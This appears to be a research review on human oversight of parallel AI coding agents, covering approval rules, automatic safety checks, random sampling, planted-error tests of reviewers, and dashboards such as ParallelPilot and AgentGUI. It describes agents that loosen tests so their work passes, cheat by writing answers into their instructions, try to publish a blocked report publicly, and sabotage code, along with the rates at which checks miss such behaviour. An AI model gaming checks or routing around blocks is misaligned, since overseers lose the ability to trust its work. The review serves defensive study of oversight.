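One way to choose those decisions is to require approval only for actions that are irreversible or could do serious damage. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its public interface were irreversible. At that rate, 1,000 actions would lead to 8 requests. Reviewing them with the fullest prompts in Hossain and colleagues' study, at 33 seconds each, would take less than 5 minutes. Approving all 1,000 actions at 16 seconds each would take about four and a half hours. Developers also seem to want this kind of limit. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were that agents should be bounded, observable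 or reversible.

The 0.8% is only a rough guide, because an AI model classified the actions without seeing their full context. The risk of an action also depends on the stakes, not just on whether it can be reversed. A routine email is irreversible but usually harmless, while a reversible error in a payment system can lose money before anyone reverses it. A change such as the loosened test is easy to reverse only if somebody notices it before other work depends on it.

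People can also approve a plan instead of each step. A plan shows how the steps fit together, and people seem to read plans, judging by how often they reject them. But agents don't always follow their plans. Departures from an expected or agreed course made up 11.5% of the failures Mittal and colleagues collected. Approving a plan works only if software compares the agent's later actions with the plan and reports the differences.

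Lasting permissions should also be narrow. "Always allow" could cover one command in one folder, as in the system that *Options, Not Clicks* tested, instead of everything a tool can do. The developer then gets fewer prompts without giving the agent unlimited access.

### Automatic checks first

Software can check every action. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its success didn't decline over a session. Since August 2026, Claude Code has used this check by default on several plans. The check blocks risky actions, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

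Adding a person after the check would have helped very little in that experiment. The check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only 6 of those 116. But the testers were answering a long series of ordinary prompts. People might do better as a second line of defence if they saw only a few requests, each with an explanation of its consequences.

Automatic checks also miss things. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's check with artificial attacks, and after revisions the check still missed 7% of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. An agent may also respond to a blocked action by trying another way. At Anthropic, an agent that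 failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public website instead, and the check had to catch that too. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A check for dangerous commands also doesn't assess the quality of the work. Editing a test is an ordinary action, so the agent in the opening example would pass. Other software can run the original tests, compare the changed files with the instructions, and look for edits to the tests. These checks should run before human review, so the developer doesn't spend time finding faults a program could have found. However, they can create automation bias, since a developer who sees that every check has passed may read the rest less carefully. The dashboard should therefore list what the checks did not cover.

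### Reviewing samples

If a developer can't read everything, reading a random sample carefully may be better than skimming it all. A sample also gives an estimate of how often agents go wrong, which skimming can't provide. The review should cover the method as well as the result, because checking only the result would miss a case like the single fly.

The main drawback of sampling is that it often misses rare faults. If a developer reviews one finished task in ten, a single bad task has a 90% chance of getting through. A developer needs a fairly large sample even to find out that there is a problem. If 5% of tasks are bad, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one bad task, and it takes a sample of 59 to raise that chance to 95%.

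Sampling is therefore best for work where an occasional mistake is acceptable, such as an internal prototype. The developer should review all the work on something like a payment system. When sampling, the developer can check a larger share of new kinds of task, or of work done after a change of AI model. Tasks must still be chosen at random within each group. If the agent could predict which tasks would be reviewed, or the developer chose the easy ones, the estimate would be too optimistic.

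### Testing the reviewer with known errors

When a reviewer approves everything, the agents may be doing excellent work or the reviewer may have stopped paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agents' output to find out which. If the reviewer misses several, the organisation can give them a break, a different task or more training. In its experiment, Anthropic ran this kind of test and found a weakness that the 97% approval rate alone could not have proved.

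A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of one person's catch rate, though. A reviewer who catches 8 out of 10 might have a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Planting enough errors for a precise estimate takes time away from real work, and people may learn to recognise the planted kind while still missing others. A missed planted error could also end up in the finished product, so the software must remove every planted error automatically before anyone can use the work.

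The results can also harm the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use it to judge performance. Reviewers who fear that may hunt for planted errors and reject sound work to be safe. It is better to combine the results across a team and use them to judge the review process. If most reviewers miss a loosened test, the dashboard probably needs to make changed tests more visible.

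### Rules for when to require approval

The table combines these methods. Its boundaries are suggestions, and a team would have to adjust them to its own work.

| Kind of action | Before the agent acts | After the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edits and tests inside the project | Automatic check only | Automatic tests, then review of all or a sample of the work, depending on the stakes |
| Changes to tests, or to other ways of judging the work | Automatic check only | The developer reads every change before accepting the work |
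| Reversible changes to shared or live systems | Approval if the stakes are high or the check is unsure | The developer confirms that the system still works and that the change can be undone |
| Irreversible actions with serious consequences | Approval, with the exact action, its consequence and the original instruction | The dashboard keeps a record that the agent can't edit |
| Anything the developer has forbidden | Block | The developer sees repeated attempts |

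Under these rules, the agent working on customer records would need approval to delete them permanently, and the prompt would state how many records the agent would delete and whether a backup exists. The upgrade agent could install a new version of its library in a test copy of the project without asking. The agent that loosened a test could also make that edit without asking, because stopping it for every edit would bring back approval fatigue. But the developer would have to see that the permitted error had risen from 1% to 10% before accepting the faster report.

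## Dashboards built and tested for AI agents

Researchers have only recently begun to test dashboards on people who supervise several AI agents. The most informative experiment concerns ParallelPilot, a tool from Microsoft Research for developers who run several coding agents at once. Long and colleagues designed it after interviewing 14 such developers about the methods they had devised.

### How many agents developers run

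The interviewees estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time running several agent sessions in parallel, 49% with a single session and 6% without AI. Eight of the 14 usually had three sessions open, and most had between two and four. The largest number they had run at once ranged from three to eight, though one developer also described sending small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud.

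These habits may not be typical of developers, because Long and colleagues recruited people with extensive experience of parallel sessions, half of whom were doctoral students on research internships. The figures also count open sessions, and the number open may exceed a developer's fan-out.

Developers usually started a second agent because they were waiting for the first, but their spare time soon filled up. One developer who ran five or six agents at once was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect", which suggests utilization close to 100%.

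### Five practices

Long and colleagues grouped the developers' methods into five practices: planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging.

The developer plans before any agent starts, splitting a large goal into small tasks, picking one to follow closely, and writing down the relevant files, the constraints and what counts as success. Nine interviewees had turned notes like these into reusable instructions.

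Eleven developers isolated their agents by dividing the work so that no agent would touch another's output. Some also relied on version control, for example by using worktrees, which are separate working copies of a project's files. One developer found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

Logging means keeping a record outside the chat window. Seven developers kept text files of decisions and results, which they could reread or give to the next agent as background. Observing means arranging the screens so that every agent is easy to check. Ten developers could see all their sessions at a glance, although some had to shrink the windows so much that details were easy to miss.

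These developers decided which agents needed attention first by using improvised signs, such as a spinning symbol that had stopped. A stopped symbol doesn't show whether an agent has finished or has a question, and the developers overlooked questions and errors more than any other events.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) divides developers' oversight differently, into setting limits before delegating a task, planning it with the agent, monitoring in real time, and reviewing afterwards. Both accounts include much work that comes before an agent has made any progress, and a dashboard that only tracks running agents doesn't help with it.

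### How ParallelPilot works

ParallelPilot runs beside the developer's usual tools. It combines a planning view, a logger and a status board.

The developer pastes the tasks into the planning view, and an AI model looks for reasons not to run them at the same time, such as two tasks changing the same file or one needing the result of another. Long and colleagues give an example with five tasks. Two of them, splitting a list of support tickets into pages and exporting tickets to a spreadsheet format, change the same file. Another, testing how a data importer retries after a failure, has to wait until an agent has built the retry feature. ParallelPilot proposes three agents working in two rounds. A fourth agent would not reduce the number of rounds, so the developer can see the task saturation before starting.

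The logger copies each conversation from the coding assistant's records every two seconds, so no agent has to stop and write a report. It keeps the full record, a summary of changes and decisions, and a one-line description of current activity. An AI model writes the two shorter versions, so they could repeat an agent's false claim.

The status board sorts tasks into three columns: done, running now and next. A task's card turns yellow and blinks if the agent has been inactive for a long time, hits an error or asks a question. The card also shows a one-line explanation, and a click opens the agent's terminal, where the developer can reply. When an agent reports that it has finished, the card turns green but doesn't move to "done" until the developer confirms the result.

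The card of the agent that loosened a test would look normal while it worked and turn green when it finished.

### The experiment

Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers from one company. All had tried parallel sessions, but 15 considered themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced. Each developer worked on two small apps for up to 20 minutes each, one with ParallelPilot and one without. The order varied between developers, as did which app they worked on with ParallelPilot.

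Each app came with six tickets, small pieces of work with stated requirements. Two tickets changed the same file, and two depended on each other. Without ParallelPilot, people used GitHub Copilot and could ask it for a plan, open several sessions, create worktrees and keep notes.

| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
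| People who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking every agent (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Knowing what each agent was working on (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

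The last two differences are not statistically significant, and the improvement in knowing what each agent was working on is borderline significant. Fourteen of the 16 developers preferred ParallelPilot.

The 63% gain in speed is large, and it might have been larger with more than six tickets, because most people with ParallelPilot ran out of work. But nobody had to review code or merge the agents' changes, and Long and colleagues checked only that completed tickets matched actual changes in the code.

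Review would make the gain much smaller. At the average rates, a ticket took 2.2 minutes with ParallelPilot and 3.7 without. If each ticket also needed 5 minutes of review, the totals would be 7.2 and 8.7 minutes, and the gain would fall to about 20%. ParallelPilot could save time on merging, since its plans should prevent some conflicts between agents' changes.

A default setting may explain part of the increase in agents. ParallelPilot proposes three agents unless the developer changes the plan, and the average peak was 3.25 agents running at once. Without ParallelPilot, people had to decide how many to open. The peak also counts agents that overlapped with the others for only a minute. Participants expected to be able to supervise 4.0 agents comfortably with ParallelPilot, compared with 2.6 without it, but they based this on 20 minutes' use.

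### Which part helped

Participants used the plan, the logger and the status board together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But participants whose ratings of planning and coordination rose more also tended to have larger gains in tickets per minute (a rank correlation of 0.62). Larger rises in monitoring ratings went with feeling more efficient, but Long and colleagues found no significant link between those rises and output.

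The study had only 16 people and tested several correlations, so this is weak evidence that planning raised output while the status board mainly made supervision easier. However, six of the eight people who started with ParallelPilot said they later applied what they had learned when working without it, particularly by asking about shared files and dependencies. Developers may therefore get some of the benefit just by planning more carefully.

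The evidence that people became more aware of their agents is also limited because it comes only from self-ratings. Participants knew which setup was new and may have rated it generously. A freeze probe would have been more convincing.

Twenty minutes is also too short to test the logger properly. Participants rated the logs 5.1 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 6.9 for the status board. The logs might be more useful to someone who returns after a night's sleep and no longer remembers what each agent was doing.

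### Awareness without control

ParallelPilot made it easier to see which agents needed attention, but participants didn't feel much better at correcting them. Nine of the 16 found the output equally easy to verify with either setup, four found it easier with ParallelPilot, and three found it easier without it.

Some participants felt they lost touch with the details when using ParallelPilot. Without it, they had to work out what each agent was doing whenever they switched windows, which took effort but refreshed their memory. One participant described using ParallelPilot as "giving up my internal representation". Another noticed "a tendency to just keep going forward" instead of asking follow-up questions and inspecting the work closely.

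Only a few people made these comments, and a study of 16 could miss a moderate improvement in control. Still, the comments suggest that some of the effort a dashboard removes is useful. Long and colleagues recommend letting users move quickly from each status message to the code and decisions behind it. They also suggest varying the level of detail by task, since a change to a database's structure deserves closer attention than a small syntax fix.

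Warnings may not be enough to make people look closely. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

Other tools help people find and correct mistakes. Epperson, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, interviewed five developers of agent teams, who had difficulty finding errors in long conversations between agents. Their tool, AGDebugger, lets a developer redirect the agents by resetting them and editing messages. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, by He, Kim and colleagues, reports from a user study that people can effectively supervise a team's plan by inspecting and changing its intermediate steps. That takes more effort than checking the final output, so the added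 control or lower risk must justify it.

A follow-up to the ParallelPilot experiment could give some developers only the planning view and others only the status board. The developers' work should include review and merging, and each app could contain a planted fault, such as a loosened test. If developers with the status board completed more tickets but found fewer faults, the extra speed might not be worthwhile.

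### AgentGUI

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard that draws agents as workers in a pixel-art office, each with a desk. Opening a desk shows the agent's task, files and activity. The user can view the activity as a list of events, a timeline, a terminal view or a technical log. The user can also interrupt an agent with a message, edit its task, or switch it to a more powerful model partway through.

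Zhao and colleagues tested the display with eight people, using records of finished runs. Each person studied one run in AgentGUI and another in the standard viewer for the same kind of agent, and answered about 14 questions on each run. The questions included how the agent had spent its time and what files it had produced.

People took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the standard viewer. They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the standard viewer, though one very low score widened that gap. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI. Both viewers contained the same kinds of information, so the improvement probably came from the way AgentGUI organised it. The largest savings were on questions about output files and the use of time, which suggests that a file list and a timeline are worth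 including.

However, participants had specific questions to answer and guidance on where to look, whereas a supervisor often doesn't know there is anything to look for. In one run, the agent was supposed to improve a set of instructions for answering medical questions. It wrote the answers to the practice questions into those instructions, which the task prohibited. It scored 100% on the practice questions but 42% on the test. This kind of cheating resembles loosening a test, and the experiment didn't measure whether people would discover it unprompted. It also didn't involve steering several live agents.

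AgentGUI includes an automated manager, an AI model that audits other agents. The manager turns a task into criteria, looks for evidence in the agent's record and files, and either marks the task solved or sends the agent back with comments. In a separate test without human supervisors, small AI models had to produce 15 files from an invented patient's records. A single audit raised the completion rate for each of the four models. The largest gain was from 44% to 78%, while the strongest model rose from 92% to 98%.

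The audits accounted for no more than 1% of the text the models processed. The scoring program checked only whether the files were present, so a simple list of missing files might have worked as well. An audit like this could keep obviously unfinished work out of a developer's queue, but the test provides no evidence that it would catch finished work that is wrong.

### Dashboards in longer use

Short experiments can't show how well a dashboard works for projects that last for weeks. In *Project Progress Desk*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a dashboard that they began using in September 2026. About 30 members of their laboratory now use it. It shows each project in one row, with a progress bar and a colour for its status. One workspace had 36 projects, ten of which were blocked or waiting for a decision.

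The progress bar follows a weighted checklist. When an agent finishes a task, it writes a "receipt" that lists the result, the supporting files, anything blocking further work and the next step. The Desk accepts the receipt only if the work is on the checklist and the files are inside the project and match the digital fingerprints in the receipt.

Suppose a set of 30 test runs counts for 30% of a project. If an agent's receipt raises the number of finished runs from 17 to 23, the bar advances by 6 percentage points. Dark shading marks progress backed by receipts, and lighter shading marks earlier estimates.

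A progress bar based on a checklist is more informative than an agent's own estimate of how much it has done. In one hardware project, all 30 component checks had passed, but the bar showed 25% because other work was unfinished. A separate agent writes the checklist, so the working agents can't simply choose easier goals.

The fingerprint in a receipt can show that a file hasn't changed since the agent wrote the receipt, but not that the result is sound. If the agent working on the slow report filed the results of its loosened test, the bar would still advance. Ye and colleagues have not yet compared the Desk with an ordinary project table, so the evidence for its benefits comes from their own experience. They plan to test how well people find blocked projects and choose what to work on next.

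*DoubleAgents* (2025) deals with a different task, scheduling speakers for a seminar series. Its display shows confirmed speakers, tentative bookings and empty dates. Long and colleagues report that three week-long deployments saved time and reduced the effort of reviewing, even for experts. Long also led this work, so it is not independent support for the approach. Progress is also easier to display for seminars than for software, because it is clear whether a date has a confirmed speaker.

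Long and colleagues also cite a less encouraging six-week deployment of three research agents. Running the agents in parallel made overseeing them more work, and the amount of information became overwhelming. In response, the deployment's researchers sorted the agents' records into categories.

### What current products show

Commercial tools now include dashboards. Anthropic introduced agent view, a single screen for all of a developer's Claude Code sessions, as a research preview (*Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026*). In *Agent view in Claude Code*, the company says people running agents in parallel had to manage multiple terminal tabs and an "overloaded mental ledger" of what to do next.

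Anthropic's documentation page *agent view* describes a list that puts sessions ready for review or waiting for input above those that are working or completed. Each row has a one-line summary of what the session is doing, what it needs or what it produced. While agent view is open, the developer gets a notification when a session needs input, finishes or fails. An earlier version of the page, *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, gives the status icons' colours, including yellow for sessions that need input, green for success and red for failure.

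The developer can open a small panel to read an agent's question and reply without opening the conversation. The panel shows how long the agent has been waiting, but waiting time is a poor guide to which agent to help first. To respond to a permission prompt, the developer has to open the session, where a short recap describes what happened in the meantime. Opening the session slows routine approvals but puts the request in context. Most new sessions in a project under version control get their own worktree before they edit files.

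Failed sessions appear under "Completed", so a developer who skims the headings may overlook one despite its red icon. Agents that a session starts don't get their own rows, which makes it harder to spot an unusual agent in a group.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a desktop app that can run conversations from several projects side by side. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex app features* described a sidebar with the agent's plan, sources, output files and a summary. By default, the app must be in the background to send a notification when a task finishes or needs approval, so a developer reading one conversation in the app would get no notification about another unless they changed the setting.

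According to OpenAI's *Codex app*, people can also steer agents and approve actions from a phone. A user on OpenAI's forum complains in *Codex approval requests should trigger mobile push notifications* that approval requests are too easy to miss because the button can be small and low on the screen. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but developers in the ParallelPilot interviews also had trouble with unanswered requests.

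Codex can also run tasks on a schedule. In *Mastering the Codex Desktop App*, Vaughan (2026) explains that the app sends runs with findings to an inbox and archives the rest. This keeps the inbox short, but it also hides any run that wrongly found nothing.

GitHub organises its display around tasks. According to *AgentLogs* (2026), an "Agents" tab lists recent tasks. Each task usually leads to one pull request (a proposed set of changes for people to review). A task contains one or more sessions, and the website shows a shortened log of each session. GitHub can also run other companies' agents, such as Claude and Codex, so one list can cover several kinds of agent.

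The table compares three of the tools with features that earlier experiments support.

| Feature and evidence | ParallelPilot | Claude Code agent view | Codex app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that an agent has stopped: unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment | Blinking yellow card with an explanation | Yellow icon, place near the top of the list, notification | Notification, by default only while the app is in the background |
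| Free choice from a full list: robot operators marked victims faster than with a forced order | Cards in three columns | Groups by state; the developer can pin and reorder sessions | Conversations by project; inbox for scheduled runs |
| Log of specific changes: people monitoring aircraft reported every change | AI-written summary of changes and decisions | Short recap on opening a session | List of code changes and a task summary |
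| Analysis of how the work is going: students learned more when teachers had it | Detection of errors and long inactivity | Summary of current activity | Agent's plan and task summary |
| Approval prompt that states the consequence: people approved fewer unsafe requests | Developer responds in the agent's terminal | Developer opens the session to respond | Developer approves once or for the whole session |

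The evidence comes from other tasks, so a matching feature may not have the same effect here. All three tools can signal that an agent has stopped, but they do less to check whether a running agent is still doing what the developer wanted.

In agent view, the question about customer records would appear under "Needs input". The page layout would appear under "Ready for review" if the agent had opened a pull request. The routine upgrade and the slow report would appear under "Working", and the summary of the agent's work on the slow report might accurately describe it as making the report faster.

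When the agent opened a pull request, agent view would add the pull request's number to the row. The number turns green once the automatic checks have passed and no review is blocking the change. Anthropic advises developers to review and merge at that point. The loosened test could be one of those checks, and it would pass.
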